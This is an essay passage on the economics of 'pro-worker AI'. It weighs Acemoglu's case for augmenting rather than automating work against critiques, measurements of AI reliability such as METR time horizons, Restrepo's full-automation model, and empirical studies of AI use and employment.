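The answer to the paradox is that a skill can become both more common and more valuable if demand for it grows faster than supply. Acemoglu and colleagues expect new tasks to have this effect. They don't oppose leveling either, and their licensing proposal would let nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do. The comparison with schooling is a stronger objection to the claim that any category is "unambiguously" good. Few technologies would qualify if they had to harm no worker. The car, for example, created the job of auto mechanic but took work away from the people who shod horses.

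The economics writer Noah Smith had made a similar complaint about Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 book. In Noahpinion's *Book review* he notes that they credit the telegraph with creating tasks for workers, although it also replaced messengers, and that they blame modern communications for sending jobs abroad. He worries that sorting inventions by their effects becomes a "just-so story". He also notes that they blame textile machines for stagnant incomes in early industrial Britain, whereas wages in China soared while garment workers there used later versions of those machines. Much else differed between the two countries, so the comparison doesn't show what caused either outcome. Such differences also make it hard to infer a machine's effect on wages from the machine alone.

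Tadepalli generalizes the complaint, claiming that AI's effect on labor is a property of the economy and not of AI. He separates two parts of the definition of pro-worker technology: expanding what workers can do, which is a fact about the tool, and making their skills more valuable, which is not. Fertilizer, for example, raises harvests without taking over anyone's task, but farms end up needing fewer workers because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. The result can also depend on how many farmers use it. A single farmer who buys fertilizer can sell a bigger harvest at the going price and might hire help to bring it in, but when all farmers buy it, the price falls.

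Cash machines are his opposite case. They took over one of a bank teller's main tasks but also increased the demand for bank branches, which helped teller employment. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, ends the story here and presents it as proof that planners cannot foresee how a technology will affect jobs, though the post itself forecasts that AI will raise productivity and, eventually, wages. Tadepalli, drawing on an essay by David Oks, continues the story to the iPhone. Teller employment fell only after mobile banking reduced the need for branches.

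Tadepalli says that the iPhone "certainly meets" the definition of a pro-worker technology and was never meant to imitate workers. This example is less convincing than the fertilizer case. A banking app that lets customers make a payment themselves takes over part of the teller's job, so the app would count as automation under the task model, which would correctly predict the direction of the change. But nobody could have predicted from the phone alone that someone would write the app.

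Design may also affect whether a technology augments or automates. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, call for "white box" agents, AI systems that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people can intervene along the way. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs directly, with no source code for anyone to read. They think such agents would replace software engineers instead of amplifying their abilities. The argument is persuasive about what an engineer can do with the tool, but it leaves open how many engineers firms will hire. Unger and Narayanan also acknowledge that the records of how people work that developers need to train white-box agents are useful for training replacements.

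Acemoglu's position is milder than the phrase "pro-worker AI" suggests. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a regulator would have to inspect how each firm uses AI. Acemoglu answered that he had never argued for that and did not believe in it. He wants AI to both automate work and create new tasks, and he worries about the balance between them. When Cowen objected that new tasks often come from machines, Acemoglu agreed completely. But he thinks firms can influence the balance. He said that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they brought in robots, while American carmakers did not.

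This version doesn't require anyone to classify tools in advance. Economists can measure afterward whether new tasks have kept pace with automation across an economy, much as they measure inflation without predicting each price. It also leaves a smaller role for policy. Acemoglu told Cowen that change has to start with the aspirations of technology companies and that public policy has a supporting role. Yet five months earlier, he and his coauthors had written that, as economists, they had little to say about changing the ideology of a scientific field.

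Acemoglu also argues that in a democratic society, democratic institutions should decide the direction of such an important technology, a view reprinted in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. In the same exchange, Gans criticizes Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe uses, arguing that it would hold back experimentation and leave it to a few. The proposal concerned misbehaving AI agents, not jobs, but the same objection would apply to any rule requiring tools to be approved before anyone had tried them.

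### Policies that do not need the label

Gans and AEI overstate their case when they say that Acemoglu and colleagues have not identified a market failure. Automation that is profitable only because it takes rents away from workers is a clear market failure, as the $10 million loss in the example shows, and so is a tax system that favors machines over people. Gans is right, though, that most of the nine policies have no obvious connection to a particular failure, and nobody has shown how large the failures are.

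Policies that would have to certify a tool as pro-worker face the most difficulty. Tadepalli gives the example of More Like This, a search tool that helps examiners at the US patent office find earlier inventions. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively approve of it, provided that examiners use it to make deeper comparisons and not just to work faster. An official awarding a grant or prize could not know beforehand how examiners would use it. Grants could still pay for research on how people and AI work well together, which Acemoglu and colleagues recommend because some combinations do worse than the person or the AI alone. Tests like those Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed would measure success, although a higher capability score would not guarantee higher wages.

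Public purchasing is more promising than Tadepalli allows. Governments fund 92 percent of school spending in the United States, so they buy the software and largely determine how many teachers work with it. If a tool halves marking time, a school district can use the time saved for small-group lessons and keep all its teachers. The district would have to be willing to pay for this, but it wouldn't have to guess how a market will respond.

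The policies on incentives don't require anyone to classify a technology. Tadepalli finds them coherent but regards them as redistribution. That understates the effect of equal taxation, which would also change which machines firms buy. Antitrust enforcement may be worthwhile for other reasons, but its effect on workers is hard to predict, because more competition among AI companies could make automation cheaper. Giving workers a say suits cases like Companion and Flex, since employees can judge a tool by what their employer does with it. But established workers might use their say to keep newcomers out, which is the problem that looser licensing is supposed to solve.

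Protecting workers' expertise would affect helpful tools as well as harmful ones. The imaginary AMT Assistant learns from a vast set of cases that experienced mechanics have handled, and Schneider's real assistant learned from documents that engineers wrote. If each of those people could refuse to let their work be used, developers might never build such tools. A right to payment would discourage developers less, and it would give mechanics some income from the tool whether it assisted or replaced them.

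## Does the distinction hold for general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model can help with a job and may later do all of it, whereas a cable stripper will never wire a house by itself. Suppose a translator uses a model that suggests better phrasing. A year later, her agency gives the same model the source texts and sends clients the unedited output. The agency didn't need a different kind of tool. Either it could have done this from the start and chose not to, or it was waiting for the model to get good enough.

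If the agency had a choice, taxes, training or better-designed products could influence that choice. But if AI assists people only until it can work alone, such measures can at most delay automation. Licklider expected something like this when he described human-computer symbiosis as an interim stage.

### Why an assistant can make mistakes

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that AI will succeed more often as a collaborator than as a replacement. A tool that works alone must deliver "near-flawless performance almost all the time", since nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that made up numbers. A stethoscope can miss a lot and still be useful, because the doctor makes the diagnosis. Modern AI improvises, whereas older software followed fixed rules. They argue that improvising makes AI less trustworthy on its own but more valuable to an expert who can judge its suggestions.

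How reliable AI must be before a firm automates a task depends on what mistakes cost and how easily someone can catch them, so "near-flawless" is too strict as a general rule. Suppose a worker does a task for $50, while an AI system does it for $1 but gets one in ten wrong. If a reviewer can check each result for $10 and the worker redoes the failures, the average cost is 1 + 10 + 5 = $16. The firm will automate, and its spending on human labor falls from $50 a task to $15. If checking costs $45, because the reviewer has to repeat most of the work, the total is $51 and the firm keeps the worker. AI's unreliability therefore protects people whose work is hard to check. It also limits AI's value as a collaborator, since advice that takes as long to verify as to work out is not much help.

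Acemoglu made a related case in a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). His own experience shows how a flawed tool can be useful. In 1997 he developed repetitive strain injuries in both arms and began dictating to a program that was about 95 percent accurate. It let him keep working, though he had to catch its errors.

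The essay also explains his estimate, made two years earlier, that AI would replace no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He expected that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. Judging by how electricity, computers and other technologies had spread, he thought firms would actually automate about a quarter of that within the decade, or 5 percent of all work. The figure is a share of work, so it doesn't mean that 5 percent of people will lose their jobs.

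Acemoglu acknowledges that models have since improved much faster than he and many others expected. This affects the share of work AI could do more than the fraction of that share firms would automate. If AI could do 60 percent of the work and firms still automated only a quarter of that 60 percent, the estimate would triple to 15 percent. His remaining defense is that firms adopt technology slowly and that few applications have yet transformed production. That is a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't show that firms will eventually prefer collaboration.

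Unger and Narayanan want to make collaboration more attractive by improving the technology. Besides their "white box" agents, which show their intermediate steps, they want AI that responds fast enough for people to work with it in real time. They compare current agents to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask him a question, so you can delegate work to him but can't have a conversation.

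White-box agents need records of people's work. Software developers have left many such records in public code repositories, but lawyers, doctors and many scientists have not made theirs public. Companies are already collecting the missing records, often to automate the work.

### How reliable is AI now?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by "time horizons". A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, they reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

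Succeeding half the time is a long way from near-flawless. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization explains that it doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A rough calculation shows how large the gap could be. METR fits a logistic curve, which, on a logarithmic scale of task length, amounts to

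p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^*b*,

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, H is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* measures how quickly success falls off with length. Suppose the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of H. The odds at 80 percent are 4 to 1, so 5^*b* = 4 and *b* is about 0.86. At 99 percent the odds are 99 to 1, which makes t about H/207. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes.

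METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the others. If they doubled every four months, eight minutes would become eight hours in about two years. My assumed slope could easily be wrong, and so could the extrapolation, but the reliability argument seems stronger as a description of AI today than as a reason to think the choice will last.

Real jobs are also messier than the tests. METR compares its horizons with what a new hire or outside contractor could do, rather than someone who already knows the project, and most of its tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.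 Developers have made the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, because they can then train a model on its successes and failures. This is bad for workers who do such tasks, because firms can often catch the mistakes cheaply and so don't need a near-flawless machine.

AI companies' own records point to a large gap between tests and daily work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's results. For September 2026, the extrapolation put the length of task that AI can complete with 80 percent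 success at 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about twelve minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap in ability. A research task can fail because the idea was bad, and a person might then have failed too. But an employer deciding whether to leave AI unsupervised cares about failures whatever their cause, so the internal figures are better evidence about automation than the test scores.

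OpenAI's researchers still divide work with AI much as Licklider proposed. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it apparently regards at least part of this arrangement as temporary.

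### When machines can do all the work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what would happen to wages if the reliability problem disappeared. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without it, and "supplementary" otherwise. Bottleneck work that only people did would become so valuable that automating it would be worth almost any amount of computing power. The economy therefore automates all bottleneck work, though people may still do some supplementary work.

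In the long run, output in his model depends linearly on computing and labor. A simplified version is

Y = A(Q + *q*L),

where Q is the amount of computing, L is hours of human work, *q* is the computing needed to replace one of those hours, and A is what a unit of computing produces. An hour of labor adds A*q* to output, so that is the wage. If a worker asked for more, her employer could rent the computing instead.

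Suppose it takes 10 units of computing to replace an hour of work, and each unit could earn $4 elsewhere, so the wage is $40 an hour. With 1,000 hours of labor and 10,000 units of computing, workers receive half of all income. If computing grows to 990,000 units, they still earn $40 an hour but receive only 1 percent of income. The ceiling on wages depends on what computing could earn in its best alternative use, so wages need not fall to zero and could even exceed today's. But if engineers could do the same work with 5 units, the wage would fall to $20.

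In such an economy, AI could still augment people in Engelbart's sense, but it couldn't raise the market value of their work above the cost of replacing it. Most income would go to the owners of computing power, so workers' living standards would depend heavily on whether they owned some computing power or received a share of that income through taxes.

Restrepo's result depends on machines being able to replace every kind of work at a finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends his model to make physical tasks costlier to automate than cognitive ones, and concludes that physical bottlenecks can preserve a positive share of income for labor even if computing grows without limit. Customers might also insist on a human for some services, such as live music, in which case a machine's performance would not be a full substitute. Both exceptions offer little protection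 to jobs such as report writing.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, believe that nobody can steer the economy away from full automation. Their company builds training environments for AI agents and aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this view. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), they point out that inventors have often made the same discovery independently, and that isolated civilizations developed similar technologies. They infer that technology follows from what is already possible and what is useful, with little room for choice. They predict that AI will assist workers while its abilities are limited, but that systems that replace workers entirely will eventually outcompete systems that assist them.

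The history is better evidence that someone will invent a technology than that everyone will use it the same way. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany has closed all its reactors. The argument from competition is stronger. If AI alone does a job as well as a person with AI and costs less, a firm that keeps the person will have higher costs than its rivals. A tax change for all firms could change that, but a manager's good intentions probably could not. But if the person still adds more than she costs, competition favors keeping her, and Mechanize's conclusion doesn't follow.

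### Evidence on use, jobs and teamwork

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, classifies conversations with its model Claude by how people interact with it. If someone hands over a whole task, or only passes error messages back until a program works, Anthropic counts the conversation as automation. It counts the conversation as augmentation if the person works with Claude to refine a draft, learn something or check work. In the first report, 57 percent of conversations were augmentation and 43 percent were automation. In the September 2025 report, automation was ahead, at 49 percent to 47. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of use was automation.

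These figures show that people use the same model both to automate and to augment their work, which supports the view that there is a choice. They don't measure the effect on demand for labor. A consultant who has Claude format her slides and spends the time saved with a client would count as automating, though her work may have become more valuable. If a firm's employees all refined drafts with Claude, they would count as augmenting, even if the firm then needed half as many of them.

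Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen connected this classification to employment in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the August 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The losses for young workers were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, and did not appear where people mostly used it to augment their work.

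This is the most direct evidence that the distinction matters for jobs, but it is not an experiment. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring could have hurt the same young workers, although the pattern remained when the economists excluded technology firms. A harder problem is that people may delegate a task because Claude can already do it well alone. If so, the split between occupations reflects what AI could do and doesn't show that employers in the declining occupations could have chosen augmentation. The age pattern fits METR's comparison of AI with a new hire, who also lacks knowledge gained from years on the job.

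Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied augmentation more directly in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, introducing it to different groups at different times. Among 5,172 agents, access to the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents who had used the assistant also worked faster during its outages, which suggests they had learned something from it.

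The study compares people who had AI with people who did not. It can't show whether the company still needed the people, because nobody tested the assistant alone, a test that Haupt and Brynjolfsson's centaur evaluations would require. The assistant used an early language model, and a current one might be able to handle many of the chats by itself.

In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues compared how well language models identify medical conditions alone with how well people do when using them. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using them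 did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group.

These participants weren't doctors, and an expert would probably have made better use of the advice. The models also had an advantage when tested alone, because they received the full scenario, whereas participants decided what to tell them and often left out important details. In a clinic, a nurse who knows what to ask often has to draw those details out of the patient. A model that learned to ask the right questions would be a far better collaborator for patients, and it would also do part of the nurse's job.
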